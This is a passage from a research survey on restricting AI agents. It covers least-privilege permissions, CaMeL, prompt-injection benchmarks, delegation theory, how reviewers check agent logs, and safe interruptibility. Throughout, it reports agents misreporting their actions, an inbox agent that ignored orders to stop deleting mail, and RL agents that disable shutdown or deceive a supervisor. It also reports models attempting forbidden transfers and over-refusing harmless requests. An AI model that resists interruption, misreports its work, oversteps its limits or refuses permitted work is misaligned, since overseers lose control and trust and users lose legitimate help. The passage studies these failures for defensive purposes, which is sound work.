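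A restriction can also be added to an agent that trained without one. Grams (2023), in *Dynamic interval restrictions on action spaces in deep reinforcement learning*, tested this with an agent that had to steer around obstacles. When the restrictions appeared only after training, masking a fixed list of actions was the only effective method. Such an agent already ranks all its actions, so if the mask removes the best one, it can take the next best. Replacement and projection make it execute an action it did not choose.

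### Least privilege and permission rules

Most restrictions on language-model agents are also added after training. When the software blocks a tool call, the model can read the refusal and try something else. Much of the research on how much capability is lost to such restrictions concerns prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the agent will read. For example, an assistant asked to summarise an inbox may find a message telling it to forward the user's files to a stranger.

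The oldest defence is least privilege, which means giving a program only the access its task requires. A sandbox applies this coarsely. If an agent can reach only one project folder, the user doesn't need to approve each command to protect the rest of the computer. This saves time and makes the user less tempted to switch approvals off. But the sandbox gets in the way of tasks that need something outside it, such as downloading a missing library.

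However, a sandbox does not limit what the agent does with the access it has. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives the example of a system that permits outgoing email. An attacker whose injection succeeds can still have confidential data sent in an ordinary-looking message. Removing email would prevent this, but the assistant could no longer answer anyone.

A permission policy can be more selective if its rules cover a tool call's arguments as well as the tool's name, as in *Progent* (2025). If a user asks an agent to pay the electricity bill, a Progent policy could allow the payment tool only when the recipient is the electricity company. The designer also chooses what happens after the policy blocks a call. Since few users want to write rules for every request, a language model can write the policy from the request and update it as the work proceeds.

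*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out several weaknesses. The guarantees depend on the rules being correct, and people make mistakes when they write them by hand. The rules cover tool calls but not the agent's text to the user, so an injection can still make it give a false answer. If a model updates the policy after reading a tool's output, an instruction hidden in that output may cause it to loosen the rules.

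### Separating instructions from data

CaMeL, a design from 2025, keeps untrusted material away from the language model that plans the agent's actions. That model turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted form of Python. A separate model, which has no tools, processes emails, web pages and other untrusted material. It can extract a date or a name for the program to use, but it can't add a step to the program.

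That alone does not make the data safe. If the plan is to send a report to the address in the latest email, an attacker who wrote that email controls where the report goes. CaMeL therefore labels each piece of data with its origin and checks the labels against a policy before every tool call. The policy might allow the agent to send the report to an address the user typed, but not to one from a stranger's message.

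CaMeL can therefore allow or refuse the same tool call depending on where its arguments came from, which neither a sandbox nor a rule about the wording of commands can do. But the agent is less flexible because it has to plan before it has read the data. It handles "pay this invoice" better than "do whatever the email asks", because the second request lets untrusted text in the email determine what the agent does, which CaMeL is built to prevent.

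### Protection and lost tasks

AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark, has become a common way to measure both sides of the trade-off. An agent does office work in simulated banking, travel, messaging and workspace applications, and some of the material it reads contains an attack. Researchers count how often the attack succeeds and how often the agent completes the user's task.

Tests of a defence need to count both successful attacks and completed tasks, because an agent that does nothing is very hard to attack. *Render Before Reading* (2026) describes trials in which no attack on the model Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded, but the model was also putting off financial tasks that the user had not fully specified. The researchers changed the prompt to tell the model it had enough information to act, so that they could test the defence rather than the model's hesitation.

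*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) compares Progent and CaMeL on the same AgentDojo attacks. These attacks planted false data instead of instructions, which makes them harder to recognise. Without a defence, 49.1% succeeded. Progent reduced this to 22.2% and CaMeL to 23.1%, a difference of one attack out of 108. Progent worked when its rules covered the argument the attacker had changed and failed otherwise. Llama Prompt Guard 2, a filter that scans for injected text, detected none of the attacks.

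CaMeL did much better against the attacks in *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), which compares defences on a set of newly generated cases:

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | 2.5% | 27.5% |
| PromptArmor | 7.5% | 90% |
| DeBERTa | 7.5% | 40% |

Without any defence, 17.5% of the attacks succeeded. PromptArmor and DeBERTa look for injected instructions in what the agent reads, whereas CaMeL restricts what the agent may do. CaMeL stopped the most attacks but completed by far the fewest tasks. Its attack success rate was 5 percentage points lower than PromptArmor's, and its task completion rate was 62.5 points lower. The percentages all fit a test of 40 cases, in which 5 points would be two attacks, so it is uncertain whether CaMeL protects better than PromptArmor, but the difference in completed tasks is far too large to be chance.

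Filters can also reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. *AutoDojo* (2026) reports that on AgentDojo, a filter called PIGuard cut the success rate of attacks on the model DeepSeek-v4-Pro from under 10% to zero. But the share of ordinary, attack-free tasks that the agent completed fell from 89.5% to 54.4%. New attacks designed to get past the filter succeeded 8.2% of the time, more often than the original attacks had with no filter. The user would lose about 35 percentage points of task completion whether or not attackers adapted to the filter.

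### Tasks lost per attack prevented

*CT0* (2026), a paper on a language model for cybersecurity, tested one agent in AgentDojo on 32 ordinary tasks and 64 tasks that contained an attack. The agent ran first without a guard and then with each of two guards, called System 1 and System 2.

| Guard | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23 of 32 | 16 of 64 |
| System 1 | 13 of 32 | 4 of 64 |
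| System 2 | 22 of 32 | 2 of 64 |

The System 1 guard lost ten of 32 tasks, while the System 2 guard lost one. Both guards look good if judged only by attacks, since the System 1 guard prevented 12 of 64 and the System 2 guard prevented 14.

In everyday use, the cost also depends on how common attacks are, because a guard affects ordinary tasks whether or not anyone is attacking. Let q be the share of tasks that contain an attack, L the fall in the completion rate for ordinary tasks, and R the fall in the attacker's success rate. Then

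tasks lost per attack prevented = L(1 − q) / (Rq)

For the System 1 guard, L is 10/32 and R is 12/64. For the System 2 guard, L is 1/32 and R is 14/64.

| Tasks that contain an attack | System 1 guard | System 2 guard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1.7 | 0.14 |
| 1 in 100 | 165 | 14 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,665 | 143 |

If a successful attack does as much harm as 1,000 failed tasks, and one task in 1,000 contains an attack, the System 2 guard is worth having, unlike the System 1 guard. The System 2 figures are rough because they are based on a single lost task, and a second would double them.

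Another guard, which blocked fixed patterns of text, stopped every attack, but the agent completed only 18 of the 64 tasks that contained an attack, compared with 42 without a guard. Preventing 16 attacks meant completing 24 fewer tasks, a worse trade-off than with the System 2 guard, even before counting the effect on ordinary work.

### Why precision decides the cost

Harmful actions are rare, so even a rule with a small error rate will mostly block useful actions. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, a rule that blocks 95% of harmful actions and 1% of useful ones will block about ten useful actions for every harmful one. An agent also takes many actions per task. If a task involves 30 useful actions and each has a 1% chance of being blocked, 26% of tasks will have at least one mistaken block. The agent can often find another way to complete the task, but this takes extra time and tokens.

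Designers often can't write a precise rule based on the action alone. *SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) points out that resetting a database is routine during development but catastrophic on a live system. When the command is identical in both cases, a rule that considers only the command must either block routine development work or leave live data exposed.

One alternative is to let the model judge, since it can read the project's files and work out where it is. Hu and colleagues tested 13 models on 716 programming tasks of this sort, some with malicious instructions in the project and others with warnings that the model had to notice. The best model completed only 31% of the tasks safely. Training a model to refuse more often brings back the problem of imprecision. In a separate test of harmless requests that sound dangerous, Claude Opus 4.6 complied with only 32% and GPT-5.4 with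 54%, though both had near-zero rates of harmful behaviour on most of the other tests.

How much the user specifies also matters. In AutoDojo's banking tasks, 66.7% of attacks on an undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded when the user had left the choice of action to the agent, compared with 13.9% when the user had spelled out what to do. A rule can check a payment against the user's request if the request names the company and the amount, but not if the user only asked the agent to "deal with my bills", because a payment to a stranger might then be what the user wants.

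Restrictions therefore reduce an agent's capability least when software can reliably tell harmful actions from useful ones, for example by checking the recipient of a payment, the origin of an address or the account that a program uses. A developer can give the agent a password for the test database but not for the live one. The agent can then reset the test database freely, and the restriction doesn't hinder any task that doesn't need live data.

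## What a restriction gives the person in charge

A restriction that removes some useful actions can still be worth having if the agent would often have misused them. Economists have studied this trade-off since the 1970s, when Bengt Holmström analysed how much freedom to give someone who knows more about a decision but has different goals. They call whoever sets the limits the *principal* and whoever chooses within them the *agent*. Their theory of delegation is mostly about managers, regulators and legislatures, but it shows when a limit helps the person who imposes it.

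### The best limit on an agent with different goals

The principal in this theory cannot reward or fine the agent, and can only choose the set D of permitted actions. The agent then observes the state of the world, θ, and takes the action in D that it likes best. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) states the principal's problem as

max over D of E[u_P(y*(θ), θ)]

where y*(θ) is the agent's favourite action in D and u_P is the principal's payoff. Alonso and Matouschek (2008), in *Optimal delegation*, found that if the two parties' goals are close enough, the best D is an interval, meaning a range of actions without gaps. According to Kleiner (2022), in *Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World*, economists have used results of this kind to explain spending caps for managers, price ceilings and maximum tariffs in trade agreements.

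Suppose the owner of a bakery lets an agent order flour. The right order, θ, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 tonne. Only the agent can see θ, but it always wants to order b tonnes too much. The owner's loss is the square of the error, so ordering 0.2 tonnes too much gives a loss of 0.04.

If the owner caps orders at c, the agent orders θ + b whenever that is below the cap, and c otherwise. The expected loss is

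L(c) = (c − b)b² + [b³ + (1 − c)³] / 3

The first term covers the days when the agent wants less than the cap. The second adds up (c − θ)² over the days when it orders exactly c. As the cap rises, the loss changes at the rate b² − (1 − c)², which is zero when c = 1 − b. The best cap is therefore 1 − b, which gives a loss of b² − 4b³/3. *Optimal Delegation under Unknown Bias* (Tanner, 2018) proves that this cap is best for any b below 0.5.

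With b = 0.2, the best cap is 0.8 tonnes. The cap makes no difference on the 60% of days when the bakery needs less than 0.6 tonnes, because the agent then wants less than 0.8. On the other 40% of days, the agent orders 0.8, which is at most 0.2 too high or too low. The average loss on those days falls from 0.040 to 0.013, so the overall loss falls from 0.040 to 0.029. An owner who allowed no choice would do best to order 0.5 tonnes every day, with a loss of 0.083.

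| Agent's bias, b | Loss with full freedom | Best cap | Loss with the best cap | Loss with no freedom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | none | 0 | 0.083 |
| 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.9 | 0.009 | 0.083 |
| 0.2 | 0.040 | 0.8 | 0.029 | 0.083 |
| 0.3 | 0.090 | 0.7 | 0.054 | 0.083 |
| 0.4 | 0.160 | 0.6 | 0.075 | 0.083 |
| 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.083 |

The best cap gets tighter as b, the difference in goals, grows. Once b reaches 0.5, the agent's knowledge is of no use to the owner, who may as well fix the order. When b is zero, any cap below 1 only hurts the owner. A cap of 0.8, for example, would leave the owner worse off by about 0.003, because it stops the agent from ordering enough on the busiest days.

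Which actions are forbidden matters more than how many. An agent with b = 0.2 never orders less than 0.2 tonnes, so forbidding smaller orders would have no effect. Even the best cap, 0.8 tonnes, does some harm, because when the bakery needs a full tonne, the owner and the agent would both prefer to order more than the cap allows. The owner keeps the cap anyway because the agent would also use the extra freedom on days when the bakery needed less.

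### When nobody knows the bias

To set the cap, the owner has to know the agent's bias, b. Nobody has such a number for a language model, whose goals may also vary from one task to the next. An owner who assumes that b is 0.2 and sets the cap at 0.8 loses little if the agent has no bias. If the true bias is 0.4, the loss is 0.088, slightly more than the loss from giving the agent no freedom.

Tanner studied a principal who knows only how likely each bias is. When losses grow with the square of the error, the principal should set the same cap for every agent, and a tighter one when large biases are more likely. If b is equally likely to be 0 or 0.4, the best cap in the bakery is 1 minus the square root of the average of b², or about 0.72. That is tighter than the cap for an agent whose bias is certain to be 0.2, because large biases do disproportionate damage.

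However, uncertainty can also be a reason for more freedom. In *Robust Delegation*, Alonso, Gan and Hu (2026) find that a principal who has no probabilities for the agent's preferences, and judges every rule by its worst case, may want to allow even actions that would never be best for the principal. In *Prior-Free Delegation*, McGovern, Napp and Zheng (2026) instead consider a principal who knows the agent's bias but not how likely each situation is. This principal should allow no choice if the lowest action the agent ever wants is at least as high as the highest the principal ever wants. Whether uncertainty about an agent's preferences justifies a tighter limit therefore depends on whether the person in charge can say anything about how likely the bad cases are.

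The bakery's agent also never makes mistakes. An AI agent with no bias might still misread a spreadsheet and order 1.2 tonnes. A cap of 1 would correct that error and lose nothing, since the bakery never needs more than a tonne. The finding that a cap brings losses and no benefit when the bias b is zero therefore applies only to agents that also make no mistakes.

The model also assumes that the agent cannot act outside D and that the principal knows what each permitted action does. The second assumption fails for an agent with a code tool, because its one permitted action can run almost any program. The agent in the model makes a single decision, and the principal never inspects its work. People who oversee AI agents can inspect their work, and many designers hope that restricting the agents' actions will help overseers understand it.

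### Whether a name describes the action

In hierarchical reinforcement learning, a robot's log can list goals such as "reach the stairs" instead of joint forces. Klissarov and colleagues suggest that people could follow and correct an agent's reasoning at this level, but add that not every hierarchical method produces behaviour people can interpret. They also compare a hierarchy to the layers of abstraction in a large program, which can make the overall design easier to see but obscure important details.

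The name of an action in a log is a more reliable description when ordinary code carries out the action than when the agent has learned it. When an agent calls a refund tool, ordinary code issues the refund. A programmer can read that code, so a log entry with the customer and the amount is a good description of what happened unless the code has a bug. A learned skill has no such code to read. Suppose training rewarded a robot for getting close to the stairs. The robot might have learned to walk around the furniture or to push it aside, and the log would show "reach the stairs" in both cases. It might instead have learned to head for a red carpet that happened to lie by the stairs in the training building. In a building where the carpet was somewhere else, the robot would head for the carpet and the log would still show "reach the stairs".

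Language-model agents also misdescribe their own actions. In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), Zhou, Roy and colleagues watched eight people supervise commercial agents on five tasks, including booking travel and editing images. The agents' most frequent error was to describe one action and carry out another. In one case, the activity list included "click July 4th", but the screenshot showed July 9th selected.

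The same thing happened in a study of Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that operates a web browser. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who ordered food through the agent. The user believed the log, which said that the agent had added three items to the cart, but the cart contained only two. The log was easier to read than a list of mouse clicks would have been, but it was wrong, and the user needed to see the cart to catch the error.

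### What reviewers find and what they miss

Several recent experiments measured how well people find an agent's mistakes when they see its work in different forms. In *From Review to Reuse* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 20 regular users of AI agents reviewed finished office tasks. In some sessions they had only the chat record and the results. In others they also had a graph of the agent's named steps and how data passed between them, and they could click on a step to see its inputs and outputs.

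With the chat record alone, people judged correctly whether the agent had completed the task in 7 of 23 sessions (30%). With the graph, they did so in 15 of 23 (65%). The benefit varied with the kind of error:

| What went wrong | Correct judgements, chat only | Correct judgements, chat and graph |
|---|---|---|
| The agent took a fictional place in a CV to be in Europe | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| The request swapped the destinations of two groups of articles | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
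| The request left out a separate list of non-fiction books | 4 of 6 | 5 of 5 |
| The agent read the old reviews but didn't use them to remove duplicates | 0 of 5 | 2 of 6 |

The graph helped most when the mistake changed the graph's shape, for example by sending articles down the wrong branch. It helped little with the fictional place, because "evaluate candidate" looks the same whether the evaluation is right or wrong. People reached the wrong conclusion in both sessions where they examined only the graph, and the right one in 17 of the 23 sessions where they cross-checked different kinds of evidence.

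These figures probably overstate how much the graph helped. Every run contained an error, so a participant who rejected everything would have scored 100%, and the experiment could not show whether the graph also made people reject good work. Wu and colleagues had also refined their software on the same set of tasks.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked 12 employees of a large technology company to check answers, some correct and some wrong, that Magentic-UI had found on the web. The employees used one of three summaries and could always consult the full record too. Of the three summaries, a chart of the agent's steps did worst.

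| Summary | Correct verdicts on wrong answers | Correct verdicts on right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of the agent's steps | 39% | 92% |
| Short text with links to the evidence | 52% | 83% |
| List of requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% |

The three summaries came with different questions, so differences in difficulty may explain some of the gap. But the participants' explanations suggest a weakness in the flowchart itself. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the process looked reasonable. The agent had gone to a sensible website and followed a sensible sequence of steps, but it had made a mistake within one of those steps.

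The two studies conflict less than they appear to. A chart of named steps shows whether the agent did the right things in the right order, but not whether it did each one properly, and a tidy chart may make people less likely to check. A list of requirements directs their attention to the result instead, although it took them longer to use.

In an experiment with 12 other people, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested an interface that combined the list of requirements with the full record and linked the two. People who spotted a wrong answer took 230 seconds on average, compared with 271 using Magentic-UI's ordinary record. Overall accuracy barely differed, at 77% compared with 73%. But people who wrongly accepted an answer were more confident with the new interface, averaging 4.8 on a seven-point scale instead of 3.6, possibly because it put a green tick beside each requirement marked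 as complete in the agent's record, even if the record was wrong.

Programmers can be overconfident too. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026), 36 people completed Python tasks with a coding agent whose code was correct, failed a visible check, or passed the checks despite a defect. Participants readily noticed the visible failures. They often missed the hidden defects while feeling highly confident, typically because they ran general checks that could not have revealed the problem.

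Typed tools may also help a reviewer by rejecting faulty edits, which makes the failures visible. A reviewer may benefit more from seeing those failures than from the tools' readable names. A code tool could offer the same benefit if its designers built in the same checks.

These experiments support only the claim that a well-organised account of an agent's steps can help people find some mistakes. None of them tested people on the same task in both typed tool calls and raw code, or compared named skills with joint forces. They also don't establish whether the agent must itself act in those larger steps. Wu and colleagues built their graph after the agent had finished, so the agent was unrestricted while it worked. If a summary of an unrestricted run is just as easy to check, legibility is a weak reason to restrict the agent.

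### Approving a plan or approving each step

A person can approve the agent's plan before it starts, approve actions while it runs, or check the result at the end. The plan is the easiest of these to read because it is short and consists of large, named actions. But it can't include choices that come up only later. In the first of Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' studies, users could edit Magentic-UI's plan before the agent started. One task was to compare annual aquarium passes with daily tickets for a family of four. In six of the twelve completed runs, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, a step that no plan would have listed. Only three of the users noticed, and none of them got the right answer.

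Approving a plan also differs from setting limits. The bakery's owner decided which options the agent could choose from, whereas an agent that writes the plan decides which options the person can choose from. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies an older distinction from economics between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, which goes to whoever controls the information and takes the initiative. An AI system that proposes the options and describes their advantages may gain real authority even if managers still approve every decision.

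Checking at the end has the opposite problem, because by then the agent may have built twenty steps on an early mistake. Zhou and colleagues found that people who discovered a bad result usually read through the steps from the beginning until they found the first wrong one. In 5 of 40 trials, they never found it.

Approving every step would catch the mistake early, but one participant said they would rather do the task themselves than check each action. Zhou and colleagues therefore wrote a program to choose when to ask for a check. It compares the time a check takes with the expected time to find an error later, correct it and redo the steps that followed. It can schedule more checks around the steps that are most likely to fail. In an experiment with 48 people and simulated agents, these intermediate checks cut the time to complete a task by 13.5% compared with checking only at the end,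 and 39 people preferred them. But the shorter completion time doesn't show that people missed fewer errors.

Evidence on reviewing plans and evidence on reviewing individual actions come from separate experiments. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested ways of making people think harder about AI-written plans with deliberately missing or incorrect steps. It did not test whether people would have done better by reviewing the individual actions. A direct test would give one group the plan and another the individual actions, include some runs without errors, and count both the mistakes people missed and the good work they rejected.

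### Harmless steps and harmful results

A reviewer who judges each step correctly on its own can still approve a harmful sequence. Suppose an agent asks to read some customer records, then to save a file called "summary", then to email that file to a supplier. Each request looks ordinary, but together they can leak customer data, and a reviewer who has forgotten what went into the file will not notice.

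Small harms can also add up. An agent that may spend up to £100 at a time without approval can still spend £4,500 in fifty payments of £90. *Why Agentic AI Needs Boundaries Before Freedom*, a 2026 blog post from the United Nations University (UNU), describes how an agent's actions can escalate gradually. An agent asked to find an old email gets no results, so it writes a script to search differently. The script fails because some software is missing. The agent installs it, which causes a conflict, so the agent changes another part of the system. Eventually it decides that the computer needs a complete reinstallation. Each step is a plausible response to the one before, but nobody who wanted an old email would have agreed to a reinstallation.

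The difference between the payments and the leaked records can be put mathematically. Let h(a) be the harm that an action a does by itself, and let H be the harm from a whole sequence. Approving each step limits the result only if something like the following holds:

H(a₁, a₂, …, a_T) ≤ h(a₁) + h(a₂) + … + h(a_T)

If each payment can lose at most £100, a hundred payments can lose at most £10,000, so limiting the number of payments also limits the total loss. Judging each action separately doesn't limit the total harm in the case of the records, because reading them and emailing a supplier are each harmless alone but can do a great deal of harm together.

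Testing every sequence of tool calls in advance isn't practical, because even a few tools allow an enormous number of them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that designers build agents to work without step-by-step instructions, so the designers cannot list everything an agent might do. The paper concludes that people need to assess an agent's actions while it runs.

Checking each action can guarantee that the agent stays safe if the check takes account of earlier actions. If the agent starts in a safe state and the checker allows only actions that are certain to lead to another safe state, every state the agent reaches will be safe. The checker has to keep enough history to tell which states are safe. For instance, once the agent has read the customer records, the checker must treat an email to a supplier as a possible leak, even if it would have allowed the same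 email before. A shield does this with a model of the environment, which can be built for a small grid world but not for a whole office.

One alternative is to let another AI system judge each action in context. *ReplayRCA* (2026) describes a test in which an AI supervisor reviews each irreversible action before the agent takes it. The supervisor sees the task, the available tools and everything the agent has done so far. It can allow the action or replace it with another, but it can intervene only once in a run. Letting the agent do damage counts as a mistake, and so does interrupting an agent that would have succeeded. A supervisor with the full history could notice that the "summary" contains customer records, but there is no guarantee that it would.

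When harm adds up in something software can count, such as money or deleted messages, a limit on the total is simpler. UNU mentions a security researcher at Meta who asked an agent to manage her inbox. The agent began deleting messages and did not stop when she told it to. A limit of ten deletions a day, enforced by the email software, would have contained the damage without relying on the agent to obey.

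A limit on the total can also leave the agent more freedom than separate limits would. Kleiner analyses an agent that makes two decisions and is biased in the same direction on both. For example, the bakery's agent might now order both flour and sugar. The need for each is independent of the other and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 tonne, and the agent always wants two-thirds of a tonne too much of each. With separate limits, the owner's best option is to fix each order at 0.5 tonnes, with a loss of 0.083 on each.

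The owner can instead fix the total at 1 tonne and let the agent divide it. Because the agent wants to over-order both ingredients by the same amount, its bias doesn't affect how it divides the total. If the bakery needs θ₁ tonnes of flour and θ₂ tonnes of sugar, the agent orders (1 + θ₁ − θ₂)/2 tonnes of flour and uses the rest of the total for sugar. The loss on each order falls by half, to 0.042. Kleiner proves that fixing the total is the best possible rule for a bias this large. With a bias of 0.2, separate caps would do better than a fixed total, and a more complicated rule linking the two orders would do better still.

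Similarly, a company could replace a limit of £100 per payment with a limit of £1,000 a week. The agent could then make a single payment of £400 when the work required it, and the company would know that it could lose at most £1,000 a week. A limit on the total would not prevent a leak, since one email is enough to cause one. The bakery's rule would also work less well if the agent favoured one ingredient, because the agent decides how to divide the order and could buy too much flour and too little sugar.

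## How agents respond when their actions are blocked

Blocking an agent's actions can change what the agent tries to do. If the agent learns from reward and a block reduces its reward, it can learn to avoid the block. Whether it does depends on the learning algorithm.

### Learning from interruptions

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a robot that can sort boxes inside a warehouse for a reward of 0.6, or go outside and carry a box in for a reward of 1, because its designers care more about carrying. But it rains half the time, and then a person has to shut the robot down and bring it indoors, so it earns nothing. A trip outside therefore earns 0.5 on average, and the robot may learn to stay inside. Another agent might learn to disable the button that shuts it down.

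Q-learning and a similar algorithm called Sarsa learn different things from these interruptions. Q-learning's update uses the best action in the next state, whereas Sarsa's uses the action that the agent actually takes next:

r + γ Q(s′, a′)

Suppose the software records a shutdown as an action worth 0 and carrying a box as an action worth 1. If we ignore discounting and later trips, Q-learning values going outside at 1 however often it rains, because carrying is always the best action there. Sarsa averages over what happened, including the shutdowns, and values going outside at 0.5. Since sorting is worth 0.6, the Q-learning robot keeps going outside and the Sarsa robot stays inside.

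This depends on the software recording the shutdown as the robot's own action. If it records instead that the robot tried to carry a box and earned nothing, Q-learning will also learn that carrying is worth only 0.5. So the choice of which action to credit affects not only how well shielded agents learn, but also whether they learn to avoid the shield.

Orseau and Armstrong call a learner safely interruptible if it learns to act as though nobody would interrupt it again, despite repeated interruptions. They prove that Q-learning has this property and that Sarsa has it after a small change. An agent that finds the policy with the most reward, taking the interruptions into account, may not have it. In their counterexample, which uses a discount factor of 0.5, an agent can stay put and earn 0.9 at every step, for a discounted total of 1.8, or pass through a state where people may interrupt it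 and earn 1 at every step, for a total of 2. If people interrupt it at least half the time, the second option is worth at most 1.75, so the agent stays put.

The guarantee for Q-learning requires the agent to keep trying every action in every state, so some interruptions must fail at first. In one schedule that meets the proof's conditions, an interruption takes effect with probability 1 − 1/√n on the nth visit to a state, which is 90% on the hundredth visit and 99% on the ten-thousandth. Failed interruptions are harmless in a simulation, but a robot at the edge of a cliff could fall if one failed.

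### When the executed action differs from the chosen one

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extend this analysis to masks, shields, human overrides and even physical damage. The usual model of states, actions and rewards is called a Markov decision process. Their modified-action Markov decision process adds one more function:

P_A(a | π, s)

This function gives the probability that the agent executes action a in state s when its policy is π. It equals π(a|s) when nothing modifies the agent's actions, and a mask sets it to zero for forbidden actions. The function can also depend on the whole policy, so it can represent a supervisor who examines the agent's neural network and lets the agent continue only if satisfied.

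An agent can avoid having its actions modified in two ways. It can move to states where the restriction is weaker, for instance by hiding from the supervisor. It can also change its policy so that the restriction doesn't apply, for instance by making the policy look acceptable to the supervisor. Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning has no incentive to do either, because P_A doesn't appear in the equations it solves. The proof again assumes that the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, so it doesn't cover actions that are permanently blocked.

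Their main experiment gives an agent the choice of doing a task in a simulation or in reality. In either place, it can complete the task properly or exploit a flaw in the reward. Completing the task properly earns 0 in the simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting the flaw earns 1 in the simulation and 3 in reality. Whenever the agent enters reality, a supervisor first checks what its policy would do in the simulation. If the policy would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task, and the agent loses 3. In 10% of cases, the agent ends up in the place it did not choose.

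The researchers trained four algorithms 100 times each, and every run of a given algorithm ended with the same behaviour. The four included ordinary Sarsa, which learns from the action it executed, and "virtual" Sarsa, which learns from the action its policy would have chosen next. Evolution strategies try many variants of a policy and favour those that earn the most reward. The average rewards below are undiscounted and follow from the rules of the task.

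| Algorithm | Place chosen | In the simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Ordinary Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Completes | Exploits | 2.7 |
| Honest policy, for comparison | Reality | Completes | Completes | 1.8 |

Q-learning ignores the supervisor, who catches it every time it enters reality. Ordinary Sarsa accounts for future interventions but not one that affects its current action, so it avoids the place where the supervisor intervenes but still tries to exploit the flaw in the reward if it ends up there. Evolution strategies find the policy that deceives the supervisor. Langlois and Everitt argue that the algorithms with the lowest reward are the most desirable here, because they make the flaw obvious to the person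 in charge.

An agent that ignores all modifications to its actions does not resist interruption, but it can also fail to protect itself from damage. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) introduced a test in which an agent may be interrupted on its way to a goal unless it first steps on a button that disables the interruption. Langlois and Everitt found that Q-learning and virtual Sarsa avoided the button, while ordinary Sarsa and evolution strategies stepped on it. In a second test, the agent could get a small reward by drinking whisky, which made many of its later actions random. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa drank the whisky, while the other two avoided it.

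Whether an algorithm ignores interruptions depends on which next action it uses in its update. *AI Safety Gridworlds* had attributed the difference to whether an algorithm learns about the policy it is following (on-policy) or can learn about another one (off-policy). That explanation was wrong, because Virtual Sarsa is on-policy and still ignores interruptions.

Applying these results to language models is harder. Developers commonly train them with policy-gradient methods, such as PPO. *AI Safety Gridworlds* lists policy-gradient methods among those that are not safely interruptible unless modified. If software blocked some of a model's tool calls during training, the model might therefore learn to get around the blocks. But many agents first encounter their restrictions after training. The theory also assumes that the agent decides without seeing the result of the modification, as *Discovering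 Agents* (2022) makes explicit, whereas a language-model agent can read a refusal and then decide what to do next.

### Stating a rule and breaking it

Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, tested whether models follow a rule less reliably when they can act. They gave two older open-weight models, Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B, requests to transfer money in a simulated bank. The instructions capped each transfer at $1,000 and forbade attempts to get around it. Each model handled the same requests without tools, with tools but no enforcement, and with tools plus software that blocked forbidden transfers. Each setting included 50 requests of each type, for 1,500 trials in all.

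The table shows how often each model made or attempted a forbidden transfer when it had tools.

| Type of request | Llama 3.1 70B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 63% | 0% |
| Describes the transfer as an internal adjustment | 85% | 76% |
| Requires arithmetic first | 82% | 57% |
| Claims administrative authority | 44% | 26% |
| Describes an emergency | 12% | 18% |

Without tools, Llama never gave an answer that broke the rules. Mistral gave one for 18% of the arithmetic requests, 18% of the emergencies and 2% of the claims of authority. A model without tools can't make a transfer, so the comparison is between what a model writes and what it does. Even so, Llama refused in writing to make the same transfers that it made when it had tools. Mistral's rate in emergencies was the same with and without tools.

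Yu and colleagues conclude that guardrails can hide a model's persistent attempts to break rules. Llama attempted violations in 82% of the arithmetic trials but completed them in only 41%. However, the software blocked forbidden transfers in half of those 100 trials, so these are the figures one would expect if Llama tried to break the rule equally often with and without enforcement. They support the narrower point that counting only completed transfers would miss half the attempted violations.

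Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Says Block, Still Acts*, examined the internal workings of three newer open-weight models to find out why this happens. Each scenario described a task, some facts, a policy and several possible tool calls, one of which was feasible but forbidden. The researchers asked each model in one prompt whether to allow or block that call, and in another which call to make next. In 16 of the 60 held-out test scenarios, Qwen3-32B correctly judged the call forbidden but still preferred it. Mistral-Small-3.2-24B did so in 35 and Gemma3-27B in all 60. The models didn't execute any calls, and the researchers measured preference from the probability each model gave to each call.

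The models' internal activity still distinguished forbidden calls from permitted ones while the models were choosing an action, which is evidence against the explanation that they lose track of the rule when they turn from judging to acting. The researchers trained a simple classifier to read from a model's internal activity, while it was judging a call, whether the call was forbidden. They then applied the classifier to the model's activity while it was choosing an action. The classifier ranked a forbidden call above a permitted one 76% to 88% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing.

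A model's judgement about whether a call should be blocked had little influence on its choice. When researchers altered the model's internal activity in the direction that pushed this judgement towards "block", its preference for the forbidden call barely changed. An equally large change in a direction chosen to affect actions had 25 to 100 times the effect. But writing a verdict of "block" instead of "allow" into the prompt shifted all three models' preferences strongly towards safer calls. A developer might therefore get more from showing the model a written verdict before it acts than from training it to recognise forbidden actions better, although software that enforces the rule works without either.

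### A deliberately weakened sandbox

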